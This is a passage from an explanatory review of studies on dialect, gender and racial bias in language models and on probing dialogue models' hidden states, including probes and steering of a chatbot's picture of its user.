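| GPT-4 | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

They call the first kind of bias overt and the second covert. The contrast between the two is complete for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models that had gone through post-training. The researchers tested whether a general bias against dialects or against nonstandard English explained the results, and found that neither did. Single features such as "ain't" or "finna" (about to) were enough to bring out the stereotypes. The two versions of each tweet differ only in dialect, so the dialect must have affected the output, but we can't tell from the output whether the model first infers that the speaker is Black.

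The study's best-known claim is that the covert stereotypes are more negative than any that researchers have recorded among Americans since 1933. This is true of which traits ranked highest, but not necessarily of how strong the associations are. The measure of negativity averages the top five traits and weights them only against each other, so a model with associations a tenth as strong would get the same result. A separate measure of strength shows a more modest effect. In GPT-3.5, the dialect raised the probability of the 1933 stereotypes by about a fifth relative to other traits.

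The effect on decisions was also moderate, though alarming given how serious the decisions were. The researchers gave the models hypothetical trials in which the only evidence was an unrelated tweet by the defendant. The models convicted 69% of defendants who wrote in African American English and 62% of those who wrote in standard English. For murder, they chose the death penalty for 28% of the first group and 23% of the second. The models also matched African American English with less prestigious jobs, but this result comes mainly from older models that are not assistants. The trend was not statistically significant for GPT-3.5, and the researchers could not run that analysis on GPT-4.

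### Later tests of dialect bias

In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) tested three models from 2024 on the same tweet pairs: Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model they call GPT-4.0-mini. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on twelve traits. The researchers calculated effect size by dividing the average rating gap between the two versions of a tweet by the standard deviation of the gaps. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

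When the models rated one tweet at a time, they favoured standard English on nearly every trait, with effects ranging from below 0.2 for determination to between 0.59 and 0.69 for articulateness. When the models were given both versions together, the gaps mostly widened, and in DeepSeek-V3 the average effect grew by 52%. Other versions of Llama did not consistently show this increase. The largest effects were for articulateness, coherence and sophistication, which describe the writing as much as the writer. A model that gives nonstandard spelling a low mark for sophistication is still biased against the dialect, but this is a weaker finding than a model rating the writer as lazy.

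Kondapally and colleagues also dispute the claim that overt bias is milder, because in their tests the bias grew when the prompt named the dialect. Their results only partly support this. Naming the dialect increased the bias of DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.0-mini in side-by-side comparisons, but it reduced the bias of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama when the models rated tweets one at a time. The two studies also define "overt" differently. Hofmann and colleagues named a race and asked about a person, while Kondapally and colleagues named a dialect and asked about a tweet.

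*Aligning to What?* (2025) also used the matched-guise method, and all the models it tested associated African Americans with unfavourable traits on average, even when the prompt named the race. So the contrast in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 does not hold for every model, and developers can't assume that post-training has removed open bias.

### Word associations and decisions

Psychologists distinguish explicit bias, which people express when asked for their views, from implicit bias, which shows in quick associations. The survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025) groups tests for implicit bias in language models by whether they examine word associations, decisions or generated text. "Implicit" is broader here than "covert", because the prompt may name the groups as long as it does not ask for an opinion of them.

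GPT-4 does well on explicit tests. On one benchmark, it faced questions that invite a stereotype but do not contain enough information for an answer, and it correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, then gave GPT-4 and seven other assistants a different task. The model receives a list of words and has to write one of two labels after each. In one case, GPT-4 had to write "girl" or "boy" after fourteen school subjects. It used each label seven times, and five of the seven subjects it gave to "boy" were sciences, while five of the seven it gave to "girl" were humanities. The score adds the two shares and subtracts one:

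$$\text{bias} = \frac{5}{7} + \frac{5}{7} - 1 \approx 0.43$$

A complete stereotype scores 1, an even split 0 and a complete reversal −1. In one of the most extreme results, GPT-4 gave all eight negative words to the label "black" and all eight positive words to "white". The bias was weaker when the researchers used African names instead, so part of the score may come from the figurative meanings of the two colour words rather than from race.

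In the decision test, the model writes short profiles of two people and then assigns each of them something. For example, it decides which member of a couple, Julia or Ben, should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. Neither assignment is offensive in itself, but an unbiased model would give Julia the wedding workshop about half the time. GPT-4 tended to give it to her, and to recommend the Black candidate for a secretary's job and the white one for an executive's. Averaged over the eight models, both tests found bias for 19 of 21 stereotypes, although the decisions were less biased than the associations.

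More recent work suggests that some of this bias depends on answering without deliberation. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the association test with and without reasoning before the answer, and found that reasoning reduced the bias only selectively. *Could you be wrong* (2025) gives an example in which ChatGPT completed one of the word lists, then pointed out the bias in its own answer when the user asked whether it could be wrong. Bai and colleagues had found that GPT-4 largely missed such bias when they asked it to check its responses, so the wording of the follow-up may matter, though a single example can't settle that. Few users would think to ask a model whether it could be wrong.

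### Changing the name on real requests

All of these prompts come from researchers, but for *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) started from 1.1 million English requests from paying ChatGPT users. ChatGPT can store a user's name, and at the time it had the name in about 15% of chats. The researchers took the first message of each conversation and generated new replies as if the user had a typically female or male name. In other comparisons, they used names common among Asian, Black, Hispanic or white Americans. They use "first-person fairness" to mean fairness to the person using the chatbot, whereas a hiring test concerns fairness to people whom someone else is judging.

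GPT-4o then compared the two replies to each request without knowing which name had produced which. It judged whether giving one reply to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype, and if so, which way round. Chatbots vary their replies at random, so some pairs will fit a stereotype by chance. The researchers correct for this by subtracting the rate of reversed stereotypes:

$$H = P(\text{stereotype}) - P(\text{reversed stereotype})$$

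In response to one request for "ECE" project ideas, ChatGPT sometimes took "ECE" to mean early childhood education and sometimes engineering. If it picked each meaning half the time for everyone, a quarter of the pairs would have education for the woman and engineering for the man, a quarter would have the reverse, and H would be zero. If it instead picked education for 60% of women and 50% of men, the stereotype would appear in 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of pairs and the reverse in 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%, so H would be 10%. In practice, small changes in wording mattered a lot. When the researchers asked for "some" projects instead of "5", the difference between the names disappeared.

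Across random requests, H for gender was below 0.1% in every model the researchers reported on. Reversed stereotypes were only about a tenth as common as the usual kind, so the low figure does not come from two large rates cancelling out. The quality of replies also did not differ significantly by gender or race. H was about twice as high when ChatGPT received the name from its memory feature as when it received it from a profile the user had filled in, perhaps because the profile came with an instruction to ignore it unless it was relevant.

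The result for gender is fairly reliable, since GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.86 with those of human raters. For race, the correlations were 0.75 for Asian–white comparisons, 0.67 for Black–white and only 0.34 for Hispanic–white. The low rates of racial stereotyping are therefore less certain, especially for Hispanic–white comparisons. OpenAI also tested its own models on private data, so outsiders can't replicate the study, although they can use its method.

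### Why constructed tests find more bias

A score of 0.43 and a rate of 0.1% are on different scales. The association test includes only prompts that invite a stereotype, while the real requests include some, such as "What is 44:4", where a name should make no difference. The gap still has two possible explanations, with different practical consequences.

Constructed tests may exaggerate bias because they often leave the model no neutral option. For example, it has to write "girl" or "boy" after every subject and send either Julia or Ben to the wedding workshop. Bai and colleagues tested the effect of this. When GPT-4 considered one person at a time and answered yes or no, it agreed 91% of the time that a female student should study science and 100% of the time that she should study humanities, a much smaller difference than in the forced choice. The side-by-side ratings of tweets also suggest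 that constructed tests exaggerate bias. Eloundou and colleagues argue that people may use chatbots more to write their own CVs than to screen other people's, and OpenAI's rules prohibit some high-stakes automated decisions.

The other explanation is that the average obscures higher rates of harm in particular tasks. When users asked for a story, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful gender stereotypes was above 2%, over twenty times the average for random requests. The newer models stayed below 1% on every task but still did worst on open-ended writing. Even a rate of 0.1% would mean that, in 100 million chats with a stored name, up to 100,000 replies fit a harmful stereotype when compared with what a user of the other gender would have received. Some differences may also be too slight to see in a single pair of replies. For instance, GPT-4o judged the reply to a female name to be in simpler language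 52% of the time, although human raters agreed only moderately with its judgments of simplicity.

Both explanations are probably right to some extent, but a larger problem with the comparison is that the two kinds of test vary different things. The OpenAI study changed the user's name but not their wording. Someone who writes in African American English does so under both names, so the study could not have detected the bias that Hofmann and colleagues found. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses differences in writing style and topic. Their results are good evidence that a name alone rarely leads ChatGPT to stereotype a user by gender, but not that it treats speakers of different dialects equally or would rank job applicants fairly.

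### Whether test scores predict harm

A model's score on a word-association test may be only weakly related to how it treats people. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on this is mixed, both for language models and for the human test they based theirs on. Eloundou and colleagues cite one study in which GPT-4's gender stereotypes about occupations did not strongly affect its evaluation of cover letters, and another in which a model's decisions favoured women.

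Bai and colleagues reply that it is more useful to ask when association scores and discriminatory decisions are related, and that one condition is when the decision involves comparing people. In GPT-4, each additional point on the association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. The researchers also treat the score as a first sign of where to look for bias, and do not necessarily want a model to score zero, since it might then be unable to recognise a stereotype.

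The 2.7 is weaker support than it seems because the researchers put both tasks in the same prompt. GPT-4's word associations were already in the prompt when it made the decision, and it may just have stayed consistent with them. When the researchers ran the tests separately, the results differed for some groups. The models showed no association bias about Asian or Hispanic names but made biased decisions about both groups. For Buddhism and body weight, they showed association bias but no significant bias in decisions. A developer who used the association test to decide which groups to check would have missed that GPT-4 steered Asian and Hispanic candidates towards lower-status jobs.

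## Probes of dialogue models' internal states

Almost all of the tests so far use a model's replies or its next-token probabilities. A model can also encode information that never appears in its output, as Gemma did with "Volvo Buses", and researchers use probes to look for it. Dialogue researchers started using probes around 2020, when the models they could train were tiny by today's standards. Some of their best-known conclusions have not held for larger models.

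### How a probe works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chatbot encodes the difference between requests and utterances that give information. The researcher needs a few thousand utterances that people have labelled as one or the other. They freeze the chatbot's parameters, run each utterance through it and save the hidden states. There is one hidden state per token, so they usually average these or keep only the last. They then train a classifier to predict each utterance's label from the resulting vector, and test it on utterances it wasn't trained on.

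The simplest classifier is a linear probe. For a hidden state h, it computes

$$P(\text{label} \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

Here A is a table of weights with one row per label, and b contains one extra number per label. Training the probe changes only A and b. Suppose a hidden state contains just two numbers, 2 and 1 (real ones contain hundreds or thousands). If the weights for "request" are 1 and −0.5, the weights for "inform" are −0.5 and 1, and b is zero, then "request" scores 2 × 1 + 1 × (−0.5) = 1.5 and "inform" scores 2 × (−0.5) + 1 × 1 = 0. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1 by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. This gives 4.48 / (4.48 + 1), or 82%, for "request" and 18% for "inform".

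Many researchers instead use a multi-layer perceptron, a small neural network with at least one layer of its own between the hidden state and the label. It can find patterns that a linear probe misses, but it can also learn more of the task by itself.

### Checking the probe itself

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of a probe's accuracy could come from what the probe itself learns. Their control task gave every word a random part of speech, so "cat" might be labelled a preposition wherever it appeared. No language model could have learned these labels from its training data, so a probe can only predict them by identifying each word and memorising its label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

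The researchers tested probes on ELMo, a 2018 recurrent language model, which reads text one word at a time and updates a running summary. A linear probe got 97.2% of the real labels right and 71.2% of the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A perceptron got 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The perceptron was 0.1 points more accurate on the real labels, but it could have reached most of its score by memorising. When the researchers cut its inner layer from 1,000 numbers to 10, it still got 97.2% of the real labels right but only 80.6% of the random ones.

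Another check is to probe a network whose parameters are still random. Hewitt and Liang ran an untrained recurrent network on top of ELMo's word vectors, and a linear probe for parts of speech reached 96.3% accuracy, almost the same as the 96.6% for ELMo's second trained layer. The probe on the trained layer relied less on recognising individual words, since its selectivity was 31.4, compared with 20.6 for the untrained network. Judged by accuracy alone, ELMo would seem to have learned almost nothing about parts of speech from context.

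Control tasks do not fully isolate the probe's own ability. To memorise a label for "cat", the probe has to find "cat" in the hidden state, so its score also depends on how easy each word is to recognise there. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questioned the use of control tasks after a prompt-based probe got 74.48% of the random labels right, making it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the researchers' other tests suggested the opposite.

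A control that uses random labels also has to account for shortcuts the probe might take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether a hidden state from one step of a model's written reasoning was enough to recover the answer. States from earlier steps succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting the step. The researchers therefore shuffled the real labels among states from the same step, and all 50 of their main probes beat the versions trained on shuffled labels. A probe of a conversation could similarly rely on the turn number.

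### Eight tests of conversational skills

Saleh and colleagues probed three kinds of dialogue model: a recurrent network, a recurrent network with attention, and a transformer. Each has an encoder, which turns the conversation so far into hidden states, and a decoder, which uses those states to write the reply. The small versions, with about 14 million parameters, were trained only on DailyDialog, a set of 14,000 conversations from a website for learners of English. The large versions, with about 70 million parameters, were first trained on 29,000 Wikipedia articles. The researchers treated each paragraph of these articles as a conversation and each sentence as a turn.

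The researchers used a perceptron as the probe and gave it the encoder's hidden states, the model's word embeddings, or both. A word embedding is the list of numbers a model holds for a word before any layer has added context. The researchers averaged the embeddings of the words in the earlier turns separately from those in the latest turn. As a baseline, they did the same with GloVe, a public set of word vectors that reflect which words tend to occur together. Averaging discards word order, so this baseline can only use which words appear in the earlier turns and which appear in the latest one.

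These are the accuracies, in per cent, for GloVe and two of the large models:

| Task | What the probe predicts | GloVe | Recurrent with attention, combined | Transformer, hidden states | Transformer, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | Type of answer a question calls for | 86.5 | 86.6 | 71.3 | 90.0 |
| DialogueNLI | Whether two turns agree, conflict or are unrelated | 70.3 | 70.0 | 58.5 | 70.2 |
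| MultiWOZ | Dialogue act and subject, such as giving hotel details | 91.6 | 92.0 | 70.7 | 91.1 |
| Schema-Guided | User's goal over several turns | 70.5 | 75.9 | 57.5 | 70.5 |
| SNIPS | Goal of a single request | 97.8 | 97.7 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Winograd NLI | Whom an ambiguous pronoun refers to | 49.9 | 48.8 | 50.2 | 50.4 |
| ScenarioSA | Sentiment | 75.1 | 73.5 | 58.8 | 72.4 |
| DailyDialog Topic | Topic of the conversation | 54.3 | 62.3 | 64.1 | 62.9 |
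| Average | | 74.5 | 75.9 | 65.0 | 75.7 |

Always choosing the most common label would average 27.5%, so the probes found plenty of information. But GloVe, at 74.5%, did about as well as the combined features of the three large models, which averaged between 74.7% and 75.9%. The large transformer's hidden states averaged 65.0%, well below the 74.3% for its word embeddings.

Most of the models' small lead over GloVe comes from the topic task, which uses conversations from the same collection as their training data. Without that task, the two models in the table lead by less than half a point. On the pronoun task, every method did worse than always giving the more common answer, which would score 56.3%.

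Saleh and colleagues concluded that standard dialogue models struggle to learn basic conversational skills. Some of the tasks can't support this conclusion because individual words are nearly enough to solve them. GloVe word vectors scored 91.6% on MultiWOZ and 97.8% on SNIPS, so even a model that followed the conversation perfectly could hardly do better. Someone who mentions a hotel, wifi and parking, for example, is probably giving hotel details. The contradiction task, DialogueNLI, is better evidence because GloVe left plenty of room for improvement, yet none of the large models' combined features beat it. GloVe was also a demanding baseline for the small models because it was trained on billions of words.

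Hidden states can score lower than the word embeddings from which the encoder computes them. Saleh and colleagues suggest that the encoder brings out information useful for writing a reply and obscures or loses the rest. In DailyDialog, for instance, people sometimes answer a question with another question, whereas each question in TREC has one expected type of answer, so a low score may partly mean that the task is a poor fit for dialogue. Combining the embeddings and hidden states often gave slightly better results than using either alone, which suggests that each contained something the other lacked and supports their explanation.

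They also acknowledge that a model could have good hidden states and still reply badly, because its decoder may be unable to use them. Models with lower perplexity tended to have higher probe scores, with a correlation of −0.92 across all models and about −0.75 within each size group. Probe scores are therefore related to how well a model predicts replies, but the correlation doesn't show that better hidden states cause better replies.

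### Training on shuffled conversations

In a second experiment, Saleh and colleagues shuffled the turns within each DailyDialog conversation and retrained the models. If the models learn from the way people take turns, shuffling should make their hidden states less informative. The average probing scores changed by at most about 2 points. The small transformer's score fell from 60.7% to 58.9%, while that of the small recurrent model with attention rose from 67.8% to 67.9%. The researchers concluded that the models learn essentially the same information from shuffled conversations as from ordered ones.

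Some individual scores changed more than the averages did. The small transformer lost 9 points on question types and gained 8 on topics. Sentiment scores fell in all six models, by between 2.5 and 6.8 points. This could be chance, since there were eight tasks and the study doesn't report how much scores vary between training runs. But the sentiment of a turn often depends on the turn before it, so an effect on sentiment is plausible. Several other tasks were unlikely to reveal an effect, because TREC and SNIPS use single utterances and a conversation has the same topic whatever order its turns are in.

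The models trained on shuffled conversations were also worse at predicting replies in ordinary ones. Saleh and colleagues call the difference in perplexity minor, averaging less than 2 points, but the differences in their tables average about 2.2. For the large recurrent model with attention, perplexity rose by almost a fifth, from 16.5 to 19.6. The models trained on ordinary conversations had probably learned something from the order of turns, but these probes detected little of it.

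### Comparing trained and untrained models

Parthasarathi, Pineau and Chandar (2020), in *How To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, probed untrained versions of their models as well as trained ones, which shows how much the training added. Saleh and colleagues had not done this. The 2020 study trained four recurrent models and a transformer, with 11 to 41 million parameters, on small talk from PersonaChat and on MultiWOZ's conversations about hotels, trains and restaurants. It used a linear probe on 18 tasks built from these conversations, such as identifying the topics so far or the database query that should come next.

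They argued for probes partly because people's ratings of replies are hard to interpret. They trained one model twice from different random starting points and asked people which version's reply was more relevant. Raters called it a tie only about 35% of the time, although the two versions had similar scores on an automatic measure.

The transformer seemed to write better replies. It scored 29.4 on MultiWOZ using BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences a reply shares with the human one, while the recurrent models scored between 12.2 and 15.8. Yet the probes did better on the recurrent models in most tasks, and the transformer's probe scores mostly fell during training. The table gives F1 scores from a revised version of the study, Parthasarathi, Pineau and Chandar (2021), *Do Encoder Representations of Generative Dialogue Models Encode Sufficient Information*. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and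 counts both missed and wrongly added labels as errors.

| Task on MultiWOZ | Recurrent with attention, untrained | Recurrent with attention, trained | Transformer, untrained | Transformer, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All topics so far | 45.1 | 74.3 | 81.2 | 50.4 |
| Current topic | 35.3 | 89.0 | 80.3 | 31.7 |
| Next database query | 28.7 | 56.9 | 38.5 | 7.8 |
| How far into the conversation | 46.5 | 58.0 | 51.2 | 32.0 |

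The untrained transformer beat every other model, trained or not, at identifying all topics so far. It had learned nothing about trains or hotels, but it mixes the vectors of the input words in a fixed way that can leave the words recognisable, so the probe itself can learn that "departure" goes with trains. A high score on this task is therefore not evidence that a model has learned anything. The rise in the recurrent models' scores is better evidence, because it is measured against the same models before training.

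The transformer's fall is harder to interpret because training may have either removed information about topics or left it in a form that a linear probe can't read. A perceptron gave similar results, which makes the second explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Parthasarathi and colleagues attribute the transformer's results to the small size of MultiWOZ, which has about 8,400 training conversations. Recurrent networks keep their hidden states within a narrow range of values, which may help them find regularities in a small dataset. The researchers expect transformers to do well with much more data, citing GPT-3 and BERT as examples. Their results are therefore weak evidence about which design understands conversation better in general.

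### Larger pretrained models

*Probing Task-Oriented Dialogue Representation from Language Models* (Wu and Xiong, 2020) compared 12 pretrained models, including BERT, GPT-2 and DialoGPT. The three best had all been trained on dialogue. One was ConveRT, which learned to pick the right reply to Reddit comments, and the other two were versions of BERT and GPT-2 further trained on conversations about tasks such as bookings. For most of the 12 models, the probe scored above 75% on 13 dialogue acts but below 30% on slots, which are the details of a booking such as the price range or departure time.

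Where researchers read the hidden states also affects probe results. RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, was among the worst models in this comparison. Wu and Xiong read all the BERT-type models at a special first token, which BERT's developers designed to summarise the text. RoBERTa's developers had dropped the training task that used this token, so RoBERTa may have scored low partly because the information was elsewhere in the hidden states.

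Wu and Xiong also ran a test without a classifier, grouping similar hidden states into clusters and comparing the clusters with the labels. DialoGPT and GPT-2 ranked near the bottom, although they had ranked in the middle with the classifier. Their hidden states contained the information but differed from one another mainly in other ways. A trained probe can find minor differences and still score well, so its score does not show how prominent the information is in the model.

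Li, Zhou and colleagues (2023) published the most direct follow-up to Saleh's work, *Multi-Source Probing for Open-Domain Conversational Understanding*. They used the same tasks, except the one on pronouns, to test BlenderBot with 90 million and 400 million parameters and DialoGPT with 117 million and 345 million. For comparison, they trained a 37-million-parameter transformer on DailyDialog alone.

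With an ordinary perceptron as the probe, the small transformer's hidden states again scored lower than its word embeddings, on six of the seven tasks. The smaller BlenderBot's hidden states scored higher than its word embeddings on all seven. Its score on contradictions rose from 72.4% with word embeddings to 84.3% with hidden states, and its score on topics rose from 52.2% to 65.2%. DialoGPT's results were more mixed. Li and colleagues suggest this is because each of its hidden states reflects only the text before that point, while BlenderBot's encoder reads in both directions.

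Li and colleagues argue that a perceptron makes poor use of hidden states, and they propose a multi-source probe that uses the model's own decoder. They freeze the encoder and train the decoder together with 12 input tokens, which draw in turn on the earlier conversation, the latest utterance and the whole text. The probe adds in averaged hidden states and predicts a label. With this probe, hidden states beat word embeddings on every task even in the small transformer, though by at most 2.4 points.

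The multi-source probe scored highest throughout, but much of this may be due to the probe itself. When the researchers replaced the small transformer's word embeddings with random ones, the multi-source probe still scored 94.2% on MultiWOZ, higher than the perceptron's 91.3% with the real hidden states. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because a perceptron with as many parameters as the multi-source probe did slightly better than the original perceptron on most tasks but scored below the multi-source probe on all of them. Since the trained decoder could still be learning the task, the perceptron's results on BlenderBot are the stronger evidence that larger models encode more about a conversation than their word embeddings do.

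This improvement also didn't require training on dialogue. With the perceptron, BART, a model pretrained on general text, scored 85.9% on contradictions, slightly above the smaller BlenderBot. With the multi-source probe, BlenderBot led BART by about 2 points on users' goals and 3 on topics, but it had also been trained further on DailyDialog, the source of the topic task.

Li and colleagues report that their models capture dialogue structure. They scrambled the words within the earlier turns and within the latest turn of the probe's input, but left the training conversations unchanged. With the multi-source probe, the smaller BlenderBot's score on question types then fell from 93.8% to 85.2%. This shows that its hidden states depend on word order, but not that it learned anything from the order of turns, so the result does not refute the shuffling experiment.

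### What has changed since the small models

Early work found that dialogue models' hidden states carried no more information about a conversation than word vectors did, largely because the models were small and trained on little data. Current models do much better on harder tests. *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) tested six chat models with up to 14 billion parameters on messages in which someone shares a thing they have made, such as a birdhouse, and wants either recognition or criticism. Both versions of the message end in the same words, and only the clause before them shows what the person wants.

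Kwon worded each intention in eight ways and tested each probe only on wordings it had not seen. Linear probes were right every time in all six models, while a classifier that only counted words scored 48%, about the same as guessing. In the smallest Qwen model, accuracy rose from 74% at layer 6 to 100% at layer 24, and probes trained on shuffled labels never got above 61% at the layers reported. When the message only implied what the person wanted, for example by mentioning a birthday present or a portfolio, the probes still scored between 87% and 95%, compared with 65% for counting words.

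However, a word counter is an easier baseline to beat than GloVe. It can't connect a new wording with one it has seen, while averaged word vectors might place "flaws" close to "mistakes". Some of the perfect score could therefore come from the meanings of individual words. Still, Kwon's result is hard to reconcile with the idea that dialogue models in general fail to encode what a speaker wants. *Lost with a Map* (2026) also reports that linear probes can identify the active subject of a booking conversation in eight current models.

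The result on turn order is harder to judge, because no one seems to have directly repeated the experiment on a large model. Studies of output suggest that order does matter. *Data Selection for Multi-turn Dialogue Instruction Tuning* (2026) reordered the turns in 10,000 post-training conversations and found that consistency across turns fell, mainly on conversations in which later turns depend heavily on earlier ones. In *TurnWise*, training on multi-turn conversations helped at every turn, and performance declined more slowly over longer conversations.

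If the effect depends on the conversations, that may also explain why Saleh and colleagues found so little of it. Many exchanges in a collection written for language learners may make sense without the earlier turns, so shuffling the turns would remove little that a model could have learned. A repeat would need conversations in which the right reply depends on who said what and when, and probes that test whether a model keeps track of this.

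## What a probe score can show about a model's picture of its user

Kwon's probes could identify the intent behind a user's message. Other researchers have asked whether a dialogue model also encodes who the user is, which matters because the model might then give different people different advice without telling them why. In the best-known study, *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the hidden states of Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open assistant from Meta. They concluded that the model has a "user model". Later work has challenged their interpretation of the probe scores.

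### The conversations and the two kinds of probe

Chen and colleagues found no suitable collection of conversations with labelled users, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write 13,900 of them, playing both the user and the assistant. A typical prompt stated the user's gender and added, "Make sure the conversation reflects this user's gender." Some education prompts invited the user to mention a diploma or degree. Each conversation was labelled with the attribute specified in its prompt. As a check, GPT-4 guessed the labels from the finished conversations, and its guesses matched 88% of the labels for age, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status.

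The researchers trained two kinds of linear probe. For the *reading probe*, they added the start of an assistant reply, such as "I think the age of this user is", and used the hidden state at its last token. For the *control probe*, meant for steering the model, they added nothing and used the hidden state at the end of the user's last message. On conversations held back from training, the reading probes scored between 0.94 and 0.98 (where 1 is perfect) and the control probes between 0.91 and 0.96.

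The added words "I think the age of this user is" change what the score means, because the model needs some estimate of the age to complete the sentence, even if it would not have computed one otherwise. The control probe is therefore closer to a test of what the model encodes in an ordinary conversation.

Asking the model directly worked much less well. When the researchers had the user ask about their own gender, Llama-2-Chat declined to guess in 88% of conversations. When they wrote the start of its answer, it named the right gender 86% of the time, so it could often infer the user's gender but usually declined to state it when asked.

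Accuracy generally rose in deeper layers, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign that the probes were not simply picking up the text of the conversation. This is weak evidence, because accuracy would also rise with depth if the model were only collecting the user's wording at the position the probe reads. Each probe reads a single position, and information from earlier words reaches it through the model's layers of self-attention.

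### How much the words alone reveal

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured what a classifier could achieve on the same conversations without any language model. It used only how often words, pairs of words and strings of two to four characters appeared. Its accuracy is the floor in this table:

| Attribute | Reading probe | Control probe | Floor, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) |
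| Gender | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) |
| Education | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) |

Every reading probe falls within the interval for the floor, and every control probe falls below the floor itself. The classifier did about as well, between 0.91 and 0.98, when it had only the user's turns, so the clues are in what the role-played users write. Some of these clues are habits of the model that wrote the conversations. When Garg trained the classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's, it scored only 0.88 for age, 0.76 for gender and 0.90 for socioeconomic status.

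To compare probe scores from different datasets, Garg also defines a ceiling, which is the best score that the full input allows. The gap between floor and ceiling is the headroom, and the normalized score U is the share of it that the probe recovers:

$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

A U of 0 means that the probe does no better than the simple features, and a U of 1 means that it does as well as the input allows. The ceiling is hard to estimate for published probes of language models, so Garg sets it to 1, which can only understate a positive U. A better word classifier might raise the floor and lower U, so these values are approximate.

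For age, the rounded figures give U = (0.98 − 0.98) / (1 − 0.98) = 0, while Garg gets 0.11 from unrounded figures. The headroom of 0.02 is about 16 of the 800 conversations that Chen and colleagues used to test the age probe, so a U of 0.11 is a difference of about two conversations. Because the headroom is so small, Garg relies on the direct comparison in the table instead of U.

A similar score can mean much more on another task. Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 that probes could classify statements as true or false from Llama-2's hidden states. In one test, probes trained on number comparisons scored 0.97 on statements about Spanish–English translations. Garg's word classifier, trained and tested on the same two sets of statements, scored 0.49, about the same as guessing, because the wording of number comparisons does not help classify translations. Here U = (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49),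 or about 0.94.

Probes don't always do so well on new data. When the training statements all said that one number was larger than another and the test statements said "smaller", the word classifier got everything wrong, because each cue now indicated the opposite answer. The probe on the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 scored only 0.07, so it may have learned much the same cues. The probe on the 70-billion-parameter version scored 0.55.

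Garg concludes that the accuracies for user attributes neither establish nor rule out that Llama-2-Chat represents these attributes internally. If a user mentions their grandchildren, for example, a model that represents the user's age would probably rely on that word too, so the probe and the word classifier would both succeed. Garg suggests testing on data in which the wording doesn't reveal the attribute, but a model can't infer an attribute from a conversation with no clues to it. A better test would use clues that the model can interpret from its wider knowledge but that a word classifier could not have learned from the probe's training data, as in the test on translations.

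Chen and colleagues also tested their probes on text by real people. Given five comments from each of 3,044 Reddit users, the reading probe identified gender with an accuracy of 0.85, averaged over men and women, although it was trained only on synthetic conversations. The control probe, which had no added sentence to prompt a guess, scored 0.70. The reading probe's result is better evidence than the original scores, but it has no baseline for comparison, and Reddit users sometimes mention a wife or husband, which can indicate their gender.

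In a further test, 19 people chatted with the model while a dashboard displayed the probes' readings. After six turns, the readings for age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. But all 19 participants had a degree, 17 were aged 18 to 34, and 11 were women. A dashboard that always showed an adult woman with a degree would have been right at least 82% of the time.

### What steering adds

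Chen and colleagues also tested whether the directions found by the probes affect what the model writes. While Llama-2-Chat answered a question, they changed its hidden states in layers 20 to 29 according to

$$h' = h + Nv$$

where h is the original hidden state, v is the direction given by a probe's weights, and N, the strength, was 8. They wrote 30 questions for each attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event, and produced two answers to each by steering towards opposite groups, for example adolescents and older adults. GPT-4 then had to match the answers to the groups. With the control probes it succeeded for 93% to 100% of the questions, and with the reading probes for 80% to 93%. Guessing would give 50%. The reading probes were more accurate but worse for steering, so a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how strongly its direction affects the output.

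Steering the model's picture of its user towards low socioeconomic status had some troubling effects. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the steering, it answered that there were no direct flights.

A word classifier can't explain these results, since it has no hidden states to change. But the results don't show that the direction represents the user's age or income. Models wrote the conversations to fit each user, so a direction that separates older users from adolescents probably also separates the subjects they talk about. Steering along it would produce answers suited to older people whether it represents age or those subjects. Steering also shows how the model responds when someone changes its hidden states, and the same direction may affect its answers much less when nobody does.

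The study with 19 people gives limited evidence about ordinary use. The dashboard showed one man as female, and the model kept suggesting dresses to him although he had not mentioned his gender. The researchers saw several cases like this, in which the dashboard was wrong about the user but matched the model's behaviour. These cases are anecdotal, but we would expect them if the probes were picking up the model's own guess about the user.

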